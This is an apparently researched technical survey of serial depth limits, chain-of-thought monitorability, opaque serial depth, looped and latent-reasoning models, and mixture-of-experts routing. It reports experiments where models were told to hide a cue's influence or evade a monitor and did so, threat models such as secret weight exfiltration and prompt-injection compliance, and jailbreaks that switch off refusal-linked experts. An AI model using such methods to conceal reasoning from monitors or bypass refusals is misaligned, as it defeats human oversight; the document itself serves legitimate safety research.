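If serial depth limits models, they should fail at tasks with many dependent steps when they answer immediately, and writing out their reasoning first should help. The evidence for this is much stronger for some tasks than for others.

To answer which country the author of *The Origin of Species* was born in, a model has to retrieve Darwin and then his birthplace. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies in which models answer both single questions correctly but fail the combined one. In some cases the network retrieves the intermediate name, but its higher layers don't use it. A network with dozens of layers has enough depth for two lookups, so the circuit limits can't explain these failures. A more likely cause is that training stored the second fact in layers before the point where the name becomes available.

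Extra depth helps with longer chains of lookups. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) describes a model that applies the same layers repeatedly. The longest chain it could solve grew with every repetition and reached 25 lookups at the tenth.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured how many swaps of four objects each of 13 models could track, with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, 12 models could track more swaps, by a median factor of 4.6. Without it, Gemma-4-26B lost track from three swaps onward, although it could still report the last swap correctly.

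This fits the prediction that writing helps, but the model fails on a task much easier than those covered by the conditional impossibility result, which applies only to five or more objects. Fixed-depth threshold circuits can track four objects through any number of swaps, and well-chosen weights could easily handle three swaps.

Exact counting fits even less well. Dai and Fan gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated between commas, and asked how many there were. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. Every model whose limit they could determine lost count abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627, although the strings could be as long as 3,000. Claude Fable 5 was correct up to 317 items, apart from a few errors, and its accuracy then collapsed over a narrow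 range of lengths. Between the oldest and newest models, the median capacity grew 1.6-fold, while the context window grew about 80-fold.

Counting needs very little serial depth. Adding 627 ones in pairs takes ten rounds, and a threshold circuit can count in constant depth. The AC⁰ limit rules out exact counting at arbitrary length, but the theory doesn't predict a failure at length 50.

Written reasoning didn't help much either. Dai and Fan compared 77 pairs of configurations that differed only in whether reasoning was on. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. But individual models gained or lost a lot. In a smaller test of open-weight models, one more than doubled its capacity and another lost 40%.

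Dai and Fan argue that a written note helps only if the model can connect it to a place in the text. A model following slips from locker to locker can use the note "7" to find the next slip, but a model counting identical letters can't use the note "20 so far" to find the twenty-first. This explains why the same models could follow chains of pointers several times longer than the longest string they could count.

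Softmax may also contribute to counting errors. Attention computes an average, and the average of 50 identical value vectors is the same as the average of 51. The network can still infer the number indirectly, for instance from the attention weight on one distinctive token. If all scores are equal, that weight is 1/51 with 50 identical items and 1/52 with 51, a difference of about 0.0004. Position encodings provide other clues, so softmax is at most part of the explanation.

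Measurements inside six open-weight models suggest that early layers represent the number of letters but that this count doesn't reach the output. Within the range where the model counted reliably, a linear readout from early layers recovered the exact number 69% to 96% of the time, and accuracy fell by 20 to 50 percentage points by the last layer. Beyond that range, the early readout still rose with the true count, while the last-layer readout fell. The choice of separator also matters. One model counted to 89 with commas between the letters but only to 19 with section signs, a difference that too few layers would not explain.

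Depth limits what a model can compute, but a failure without written reasoning is weak evidence that the task needed more layers than the model has. The counting result also suggests that if a task depends on a running total that an agent never records in a usable form, the agent can fail at a small fraction of its advertised context length, and more reasoning may not help.

### The case for reading the chain of thought

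Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the limit on serial computation can help people oversee models. They expect that many of the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to an outside server, would require planning. Planning needs working memory for intermediate results, and in a Transformer any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought. Models learn language from human text, so they tend to use words in the chain of thought as people do. A monitor that reads it should therefore see at least part of the reasoning behind a complicated harmful act.

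Models also write down a lot of reasoning that they could do internally. Korbak and colleagues cite reports of agents that followed a prompt injection and wrote things like "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Monitors can catch such statements, but because models don't need to write them, training could remove them without making the model less capable. The architectural argument matters because reasoning that a model has to write down is harder to train out of its output.

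The argument doesn't guarantee that the written text will be informative. A model could give ordinary words private meanings, or write only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest internally. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and add that some dangerous actions take little reasoning. An agent that obeys a hidden command to upload a confidential file may need only one tool call, so the architecture doesn't force it to write down why.

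Experiments by Emmons and colleagues give the main claim some support. They tested models on tasks that the models could do well only with a chain of thought, and the models struggled to complete these tasks without a monitor noticing what they were doing. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), who discuss these tests in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, nevertheless expect that someone who fine-tuned a model to hide its reasoning in innocent-looking text would eventually succeed.

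### Opaque serial depth

The argument's usefulness depends on how much serial work a model can do before it has to write something. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a way to measure this. Counting layers would be simpler, but the amount of work in a layer varies, and it is unclear what should count as a layer in an unfamiliar design.

They use circuits in which every gate does one of two things. It either combines two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, or applies a function such as ReLU to a single number. Each gate adds 1 to the depth. The depth of the function f that a network computes is

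Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (length of the longest path in C)

where the minimum covers all circuits that compute f and whose size is polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. The size restriction rules out enormous lookup tables that list the output for every possible input.

Opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest computation between points marked as interpretable, meaning that people can read them. In an ordinary chat model, every input and output token counts as interpretable, so opaque serial depth includes only the work within one forward pass, however long the chain of thought is.

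Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n parallel steps, rounded up, so a sum of four numbers has a depth of 2.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
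| Total | | | | 9 |

The neurons in a layer compute at the same time, so widening a layer adds little depth. Doubling both hidden layers to eight neurons each would raise the depth only to 11, while adding a third hidden layer of four neurons would raise it to 13.

They applied the same method to Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth | At full context |
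|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

In the 27B model, 52 of the 62 layers attend only to a nearby window of text, and each contributes 185 to the total. The other ten attend to the whole text and contribute 165 + 2 log₂ T each, where T is the number of tokens in the text. One logarithm comes from adding up the softmax denominator and the other from mixing the value vectors. The embedding, the final normalization and the output step add 52, so the part of the total that doesn't depend on T is 52 × 185 + 10 × 165 + 52 = 11,322. At 128,000 tokens, log₂ T rounds up to 17, so the logarithms add 340 and the total is 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 more.

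A unit of depth is much smaller than a step of reasoning. In this model, a single dot product with a residual stream vector has a depth of 14.

### How depth grows in other designs

The formulas below show how the bound grows with the number of layers L, the length D of the internal vectors, the number of tokens T, and the number of reasoning steps R. They omit constant factors.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
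|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers | (L + T) log D |
| Continuous latent reasoning | R L (log T + log D) |
| Opaque persistent memory | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

In a standard Transformer with a fixed number of layers, the longest chain of dependent steps grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. A recurrent layer passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so a chain can run from token to token through the whole text as well as up through the layers.

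Continuous latent reasoning replaces written reasoning tokens with internal vectors, which the software feeds back into the first layer. If people can't interpret those vectors, the depths of all the passes add up. A thousand such steps in a model like Gemma 3 27B would have a total depth of nearly 12 million. Persistent memory that stores uninterpretable vectors between sessions is worse still, because the model can retrieve an old result, work on it further and store it again indefinitely.

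The entry for recurrent layers overstates the depth of many current hybrids. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, points out that Mamba and DeltaNet layers usually run one token at a time but have equivalent parallel forms. In the simplest linear attention, for example, the state is a sum of one term per token, and a circuit can add the terms for T tokens in pairs in about log₂ T rounds. Because the definition of depth uses the shallowest circuit, such layers raise the depth only moderately. The entry still applies to recurrent networks whose updates have no parallel form.

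Mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than dense models of similar size. Their experts run in parallel, so a developer can add parameters by adding experts instead of layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote software that calculates the bound on depth. It returned 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts design with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model.

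The comparison is poorly matched because the mixture-of-experts design has 28 layers and its calculation assumed 512 tokens, while Gemma has 48 layers and its calculation used its full context. Context length makes little difference to these numbers, but the number of layers matters a lot. If Gemma's depth were scaled down in proportion to 28 layers, it would be about 6,570, so the difference in layers accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap. Developers can also build mixture-of-experts models with many layers, which would shrink or eliminate the advantage.

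### Objections to the measure

All these figures are upper bounds, and nobody knows how far they are above the true minimum. Redwood Research lowered the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954 by allowing more general gates, packing two 16-bit numbers into one wire and running some operations in parallel. For safety, overestimating depth is the safer error, because a low upper bound still shows that the true depth is low. Loose bounds are a bigger problem when comparing models, since one model may look shallower only because someone looked harder for shortcuts. Redwood Research therefore suggests reporting a secret design's depth as a multiple of a public model's, with equal effort put into lowering both bounds.

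Trivial computation can also add depth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a normalization procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, and each run adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200. But each run involves only 16 numbers and no trained parameters, so it can't do any meaningful hidden reasoning. Redwood Research treats the high result as a flaw in the definition and argues for case-by-case exceptions. That seems reasonable for such a clear case, though exceptions would be harder to judge when a company keeps its architecture secret.

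The choice of which points count as interpretable affects the result much more. If latent vectors counted, continuous latent reasoning would have no more depth than an ordinary Transformer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a point is interpretable. One is to test whether people can use the information there to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to look at how the model was trained, because text it learned by imitating people is more likely to keep its ordinary meaning than vectors trained only to be useful. They concede that both require judgment.

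Redwood Research proposes a stricter rule based on training history. A point counts as readable if the model learned its outputs from human-understandable material, uses no new symbols or vectors at that point, and has not undergone training that turns the text into a code for something else. Developers can apply this rule before they train a model, which helps them choose an architecture. However, a chain of thought still counts as readable even if ordinary reinforcement learning turns it into gibberish. A low depth under this rule therefore means that the model's long reasoning passes through tokens, but someone still has to check whether the tokens make sense.

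Even readable tokens may not explain a model's answer. Text diffusion models revise a whole passage at a time, so one version might contain "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7". A reader might not be able to tell from the two versions why the answer changed.

The strongest objection to the safety argument is that a limit on depth helps only if it is very low. In the locker example, 17 rounds of asking neighbors cover a chain of 128,000 steps. If a Transformer could do each round in one or two layers, 62 layers would be more than enough. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves a related result for Transformers that repeat a block of layers about log n times. These Transformers can solve graph connectivity (whether a route exists between two points in a network) and recognize all regular languages, a class that includes tracking a fixed number of objects through swaps. So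 a depth of 11,662 doesn't rule out everything that looks like long reasoning.

A fixed number of layers probably does prevent a model from solving some problems at large enough sizes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in Markov decision processes, which model a series of choices with uncertain outcomes. If widely believed conjectures are true, circuits of logarithmic depth can't solve this problem in general. But a particular harmful plan may be an easy case, or one the model has seen in its training data.

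A better reply is that trained models fall far short of the theoretical limit. A model that loses track of four objects after three swaps is unlikely to work out an elaborate deception in one forward pass. But this reassurance comes from measuring what models can do, and the depth bound adds little to it. The reassurance may also be temporary, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better text prediction and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought.

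Opaque serial depth is more useful for comparing designs than for declaring a particular model safe. By Redwood Research's definition, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and if past trends continue, depth will double only every three to four years. A switch to latent reasoning could multiply depth by a thousand at once. Uncertainty about the exact bound for one forward pass matters little compared with a jump that large, which is why Redwood Research wants AI companies to report their models' opaque serial depth.

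## Looped layers and reasoning in hidden states

A looped Transformer runs the same layers more than once for each token, which makes the model deeper without adding parameters. If a stack of L layers runs T times, every token passes through L × T layers, which is the model's effective depth. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro-2.6B, a ByteDance model that runs its 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. Gemma 3 27B has about ten times as many parameters but only 62 layers.

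The loop doesn't have to include every layer. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers run once at the start, four layers repeat, and two more run once at the end. With 32 loops, the effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. The repeated block R computes

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

where e is the output of the first two layers and s₀ is random noise. Huginn's block receives e again in every loop, so the prompt stays available however long the loop runs. Ouro's stack receives the prompt only once, as the starting state, and each loop passes its result to the next.

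Ouro also has an exit gate, which estimates after each loop t the probability λₜ of stopping there. The chance of having stopped by loop n is

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)

and the model stops once this exceeds a threshold that the operator chooses. If the gate gives 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the total is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the model after two loops. The operator can therefore adjust the amount of hidden computation without retraining the model.

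According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), each loop adds delay and normally needs its own keys and values, so four loops need four times as much memory for the KV cache. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro-1.4B can keep only the last loop's keys and values while it writes an answer. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed at 78.9% when it did this, but fell to 18.7% when it kept only the first loop's.

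### Continuous latent reasoning

Looping is related to continuous latent reasoning, which replaces written reasoning tokens with internal vectors. The best-known example, Coconut, uses the vector from the last layer as the input for the next step. In the locker example, this vector might represent locker 7 or several possible lockers at once, and nobody can read it directly.

A looped model like Ouro still produces a token after its last loop, so Ouro's four loops make its opaque serial depth about four times as large. Coconut adds a whole forward pass to that depth with every hidden step.

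However, small changes to the software can let a looped model carry unwritten results from one token to the next. Geiping and colleagues did this with Huginn by starting each token's loop from the previous token's final state instead of from noise. The change required no retraining and reduced the number of loops needed by one or two on average. Keeping only the last loop's cache in Ouro has a similar effect, because the first loop for a new token can then read what the last loop computed for the previous token. Ouro was not trained with this shortcut and may make little use of it, but a developer could train a model that does. Estimating how much hidden reasoning a looped model can do therefore requires knowing how the software handles its states and cache, as well as the number of layers and loops.

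### Gains per parameter and per unit of compute

Ouro does well for its size. The 1.4B version scored 82.4 on MATH500, a mathematics test, compared with 59.6 for Qwen3 4B. On MMLU, which tests broad knowledge, it scored 67.4, compared with 73.2 for Qwen3 4B. But the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of looping.

Zhu and colleagues also ran small controlled experiments. Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so looping did not help them memorize more, but it did help them combine what they knew. In one task, models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations without writing any steps. A model with three layers got 11.0% right. Running those layers four times raised this to 92.2%, while a model with 12 separate layers, which uses about the same amount of computation,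 got 34.8%.

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) found that such comparisons can depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update during training. The models had to follow pointers around a cycle of 16 nodes, much like the chain of lockers. One model ran four layers eight times, and the other had 32 separate layers. The researchers trained each model five times at each of three learning rates. At the highest rate, the looped model learned the task in all five runs and the ordinary one in none. At the middle rate, the looped model succeeded in five runs and the ordinary one in four, and at the lowest rate each succeeded once. Looping made the task easier to learn over a wider range of learning rates, but a comparison at the highest rate alone would have greatly exaggerated its advantage.

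In larger models, the question is whether looping uses compute better than the alternatives. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) trained looped and ordinary models on the same amount of text. Their looped model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1 on a set of language tasks, nearly as high as an ordinary model with 1.3 billion (25.4). But the looped model repeats the middle third of its layers eight times, so each token passes through about 3.3 times as many layers as in an ordinary model of its size.

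They then fixed both the parameter count and the training compute, so a model with more loops had to train on less text. The table shows scores for models with 140 million parameters.

| Training compute (10¹⁸ operations) | Looped | Not looped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| 8 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| 64 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Looping worked better than extra text at the two largest compute budgets, but mostly didn't at the smaller ones. A developer could also use the compute for more parameters, which this experiment didn't test.

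*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with mixture-of-experts models. Loopie has 20 billion parameters and 27 layers, and it runs each layer twice before moving on to the next. The ordinary model has 30 billion parameters and 48 layers. Loopie was behind at first but overtook the larger model after about 600 billion tokens of training and was still ahead at 800 billion. Gao and colleagues describe the two as having the same compute budget, but they matched training time. By their estimate, Loopie performs about 1.42 times as much arithmetic, which it can do in the same time because storing fewer layers frees memory for larger batches. The result is useful to a developer who pays for hardware by the hour, but it doesn't show that looping improves performance for the same amount of arithmetic.

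Loopie's effective depth is 54, only six more than the ordinary model's, so a looped model need not do much more sequential hidden work than its competitors. Gao and colleagues stopped at two loops because the benefit of further loops declined quickly compared with adding separate layers. As long as this holds, training costs give developers a reason to keep the number of loops low.

The computation needed to answer questions may change which model design is the better choice. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports that Ouro-2.6B solved 26.7% of the problems on a difficult 2026 mathematics exam, while Qwen3-4B solved 3.3%. Ouro used more computation per token, and the two models had different reinforcement learning, so its loops may not account for the whole gap.

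### More loops than in training

An operator can run a looped model for more loops than it used in training. This could be an easy way to make a model more capable after its safety tests, though the evidence so far suggests that the benefit is limited. The table shows scores on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, for the two Ouro models with reasoning training, both trained with four loops.

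| Loops | Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | Ouro-2.6B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 59.7 | 68.6 |
| 4 | 71.6 | 76.4 |
| 6 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| 8 | 66.8 | 39.3 |

Prairie and colleagues randomly varied the number of loops during training, and their models did not fall off in this way. Instead, the prediction error followed a curve that flattens out:

error(T) = E + Z e^(−zT)

E is the error that remains however many loops the model runs, and Z and z are constants fitted to each model. Improvement mostly stopped near the average number of loops used in training.

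Huginn averaged about 32 loops in training, but the number it needed varied by task. On simple sentence completion, it was close to its best after eight loops. On science questions, it stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt had no worked examples, and after about 32 when the prompt had 25 to 50. The extra loops apparently helped it use the examples.

The number of loops also affects refusals. Zhu and colleagues gave Ouro 330 harmful requests and found that its answers became less harmful with more loops, even beyond four. Part of this could reflect declining ability at high loop counts, since confused answers are rarely dangerous. But in Ouro-1.4B, the internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests also moved further apart with more loops, which suggests that the model got better at recognizing harmful requests. Operators who reduce the number of loops to save time should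 therefore retest refusals.

### Monitoring what looped models write

Ouro's reasoning models still write a chain of thought, but extra loops might let them leave more of their reasoning out of it. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested this with 4, 6 and 8 loops in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. They cite speculation that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models, uses loops.

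Each of the eight tasks added a cue to the prompt. In five tasks, the cue was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it was a condition the model should take into account. Another language model then read the chain of thought and judged whether it acknowledged and relied on the cue. In the stress tests, the prompt also included an instruction to conceal the cue's influence.

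A model may solve a question without needing the cue, and the monitor shouldn't have to flag those cases. Let p₀ be the share of correct answers without the cue and p₁ the share with it. At least a fraction

r = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers with the cue depend on it. If the monitor flags a share z of those correct answers, the monitorability score is

min(z / r, 1)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one of four attempts without the cue and in all four with it. Then r is 0.75. If the monitor flags two of the four correct answers, the score is 0.5 / 0.75, or about 67%. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over the questions where the cue helped at all three loop counts.

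When the prompt told Ouro-1.4B-Thinking not to mention the cue, the score fell substantially on three tasks.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The scores also declined on these three tasks under a second stress test, in which the model was told to evade a monitor. They stayed fairly stable on the other five, which covered health, safety, knowledge, preferences and legal judgments. In one logic puzzle, the chain of thought at four loops referred to the user's guess 22 times and included reasoning about how to reach that answer without appearing to rely on the guess. At eight loops, the model gave the same answer without mentioning the guess.

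Shorter reasoning doesn't explain the decline, because Ouro-1.4B-Thinking wrote more at eight loops than at four. When told not to mention the cue, it averaged 4,177 tokens at eight loops and 3,745 at four across all eight tasks. Several other explanations are possible.

Ouro was never trained with six or eight loops, so the experiment may not show how a model designed for eight loops would behave. Wang and colleagues respond that the models remained about as accurate. But most of the stress-test prompts contained the correct answer, so a model could score well even if its reasoning had deteriorated. They also found that accuracy on the original questions held up on most tasks, which is more reassuring but hard to reconcile with the 2.6B model's large drop on OlympiadBench.

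The score can also fall even if the chain of thought stays equally revealing. If extra loops make a model worse at solving questions without the cue, r rises, and the monitor has to flag more answers to get the same score. If the monitor flags 40% of correct answers, an increase in r from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the score from 80% to 53%.

Alternatively, the model may have become better at following the instruction to conceal the cue. This would be an increase in CoT controllability, but it would not show that the model had moved its reasoning from text into the loops.

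Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size, layer count or effective depth. When the models were told not to mention the cue, the looped model averaged 78.8% and the others ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%, so the ordinary models were not systematically easier to monitor. Differences in training could hide an effect of looping, and an effective depth of 44 is not unusually large, so the result is weak evidence about models with many more loops. Wang and colleagues also cite a post by Kuhn and colleagues reporting that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting. The best test would be to train several copies of a model on the same data with different numbers of loops, then run each with the number it was trained with.

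### Reading the hidden steps

If looped models do more of their reasoning internally, overseers could try to read it there. Looping makes it easier to see which token the model would have written if it had stopped early, because every loop ends at the same point in the network and researchers can apply the model's own output layers there.

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, did this with eight looped models. In six of them, 76% to 89% of the answer tokens were already final after the first loop, and later loops mostly made the model more confident in the same choice. Huginn was slower, with 33% of tokens final after one loop and 90% only after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops. The leading token changed about as often on harder mathematics problems as on easier ones.

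The later loops may still be useful despite these figures. Many words in any answer are easy to predict, and the few that the later loops change may be the ones that matter, as Ouro's very low scores with one loop suggest. The leading token also shows only what the model would write, not how it got there.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for intermediate results inside Huginn while it did arithmetic without written reasoning. The paper found little evidence of a structured hidden chain of thought but could not rule one out. Huginn did much better on GSM8K when it wrote its reasoning down, so its loops did not fully replace written reasoning.

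Sesodia and colleagues found clearer steps in their pointer-following models, where they knew the correct intermediate nodes in advance. They trained linear classifiers to identify each node from the residual stream after every layer. In the looped model, the nodes became readable one after another, a few layers apart. In the ordinary 32-layer model that learned the task, only the starting node was readable for the first 25 layers, and then all the remaining nodes of a four-step chain appeared between layers 26 and 30. The looped model's reasoning was therefore easier to follow, even though the two models had the same effective depth. The researchers also replaced the looped model's hidden states partway through with states from a prompt that had a different starting node, which confirmed that the model used these intermediate results to reach its answer.

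But that model has only about three million parameters and does one task. The result may also depend on having every pointer in the prompt. *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) studied a looped model with 30 million parameters that instead had to combine facts stored in its weights. The intermediate facts never became readable through its vocabulary output. Trained classifiers might still have found them, because a model can represent a fact internally without being about to write it.

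A classifier can also seem to detect a model's reasoning when it is only detecting information in the prompt. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained a very small looped model on a task in which the input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Classifiers on every loop perfectly separated inputs with the leak from inputs without it. But so did classifiers on the input embeddings and on the model before reinforcement learning, neither of which could contain reasoning learned from the leak. A monitor built on such a classifier would detect that a model had an opportunity to cheat, but not whether it cheated.

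### Instability and noise

Looping can amplify small errors because the model applies the same operation again and again. Prairie and colleagues write one loop as

hₜ₊₁ = A hₜ + B e + R(hₜ, e)

where hₜ is the hidden state, e is the prompt's representation, A and B are matrices, and R contains the Transformer layers. If A stretches some part of the state by 10% each time, that part grows about 21-fold over 32 loops. If A shrinks it by 10%, only about 3% remains. Without a limit on A, training runs that failed had learned to stretch the state. Prairie and colleagues force every factor in A to lie between 0 and 1, which let their model train at learning rates five times as high as the unprotected version could tolerate.

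A trained model may also react badly to disturbances. Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the first loop. This is a cruder change than rewording the prompt, which alters the meaning in a particular direction.

Models that take in the prompt only once tolerated noise up to about half the size of the state, and one of them, Ouro, tolerated noise as large as the state. With noise twice the size of the state, Ouro-1.4B still wrote fluent text but refused only 25% of safety-related requests, down from 73%. Of 73 answers it gave in place of a refusal, only 12 followed the harmful request, while 24 answered a harmless misreading of it and 25 began reasoning but never answered. With noise four times the size of the state, all models of this type produced broken or unrelated text.

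Models that receive the prompt again in every loop, such as Huginn, were largely unaffected even by noise 50 times the size of the state. However, their loops already start from random noise, and the experiment left their copy of the prompt untouched. In Ouro, the same noise damaged the prompt itself. The comparison shows that feeding in the prompt repeatedly protects against a corrupted starting state. It doesn't show whether these models are less sensitive to small changes in wording, which would alter the prompt's representation in every loop.

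### Could hidden reasoning be safer?

Some supporters of latent reasoning think it could make oversight easier in the long run. They argue that written reasoning will become less informative as developers train models more heavily. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give certain answers can also change what it writes beforehand. Latent thoughts look very different from output text, so this training may affect them less. A single vector might also contain a whole thought, and a good decoder could translate that more easily than a private code spread over many tokens.

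Ouro's provisional answer can change from one loop to the next. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the hidden steps produce the answer, whereas a written chain of thought may justify an answer the model has already reached.

Hidden states help produce the answer in any neural network, including an ordinary Transformer. This makes them faithful to the computation in a sense, but not readable. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning is incomplete but point out that it can still add a valuable layer of safety. People can read it without a decoder, whereas a decoder for hidden states may be wrong in ways that are hard to detect when nobody knows the correct translation. One vector may also combine several ideas that are difficult to separate.

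A good decoder would also be useful for ordinary models, where overseers could compare its output with the written text. Replacing the text with vectors would remove that check. It would also remove models' need to write down long chains of reasoning, which is the main architectural reason to expect the text to be informative.

The argument for latent reasoning is stronger if training has already turned the written reasoning into a code that people can't understand. Overseers would then need a decoder for either form, and vectors might be easier to translate than the text. The experiments on small looped models are somewhat encouraging, but they worked best where researchers already knew what the intermediate steps should be, an advantage that a monitor looking for a hidden plan wouldn't have.

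## Routing tokens to experts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model adds parameters, whereas a looped model reuses the same ones for more computation. The added parameters are in parallel feed-forward networks called experts, and a router picks only a few experts for each token. Logging or overriding the router's choices gives engineers another way to control the model from inside, but attackers can also exploit the routing to break the model.

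### Inside an expert layer

The router multiplies the token's vector h by a trained matrix and gets one score per expert. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores, applies softmax to those k scores, and adds up the experts' outputs:

y = Σ gⱼ Eⱼ(h)

The sum covers only the selected experts, gⱼ is the softmax weight of expert j, and Eⱼ(h) is its output.

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, with scores of 2.000, 1.000, 0.999 and −1.000, and k is 2. The layer runs A and B and weights their outputs by about 0.73 and 0.27. If A outputs (1, 0) and B outputs (0, 2), the layer adds (0.73, 0.54) to the residual stream. C contributes nothing, even though its score is only 0.001 lower than B's.

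Left alone, a router may send most tokens to a few experts, which then get most of the training and become even better choices. Developers usually discourage this with a load-balancing penalty during training. A common form is

N Σ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. In a layer that picks one of four experts per token, the penalty is 1 if all four get equal use and 4 if one expert gets everything.

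Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a current open model, has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token (the "A3B" in its name). A server has to store all 35 billion but does only about as much arithmetic per token as it would for a 3-billion-parameter model. The model's expert layers also have a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of which other experts the router selects.

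Many of the safety experiments use the older Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has no shared experts. Each of its 48 layers has 128 experts (6,144 in total) and selects 8 per token. Each token therefore uses 6% of the experts but 11% of the parameters (3.3 of 30.5 billion), because parts such as attention run for every token.

### Do a few experts control refusals?

*SAFEx* (2025) looked for experts that were often active on plain harmful requests but not on the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). To avoid depending on one set of prompts, it kept only experts that ranked high in repeated samples. It then switched these experts off and counted how many harmful requests the model refused.

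| Model | Experts switched off | Routed experts in total | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 5 | 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

Switching off just 0.2% of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its refusal rate by 22 percentage points, though it still refused most requests. The chosen experts were also among the most frequently used, and without a comparison that switches off randomly chosen experts used equally often, it's hard to tell how much of the drop reflects general damage to the model.

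In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) compared how often each expert was active when a harmful request was followed by a refusal and when the same request was followed by a harmful answer. To find experts linked to faithfulness (sticking to a supplied document), they compared expert activity on questions with and without the document. While the model runs, their method, SteerMoE, favors or suppresses the experts whose activity differed most.

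SteerMoE raised the share of safe responses by up to 20 percentage points, or lowered it by up to 41, and raised faithfulness by up to 27. It favored 5 of 4,608 experts to make gpt-oss-120b safer, but altered 485 of 6,144 to make Qwen3-30B-A3B less safe and 500 to make it more faithful, about 8% of the total in each case.

Combining altered routing with an existing jailbreak prompt had the largest effect. gpt-oss-120b responded safely to all 50 harmful requests with the jailbreak alone, to 90% with altered routing alone, and to none with both. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same jailbreak alone reduced safe responses to 2%.

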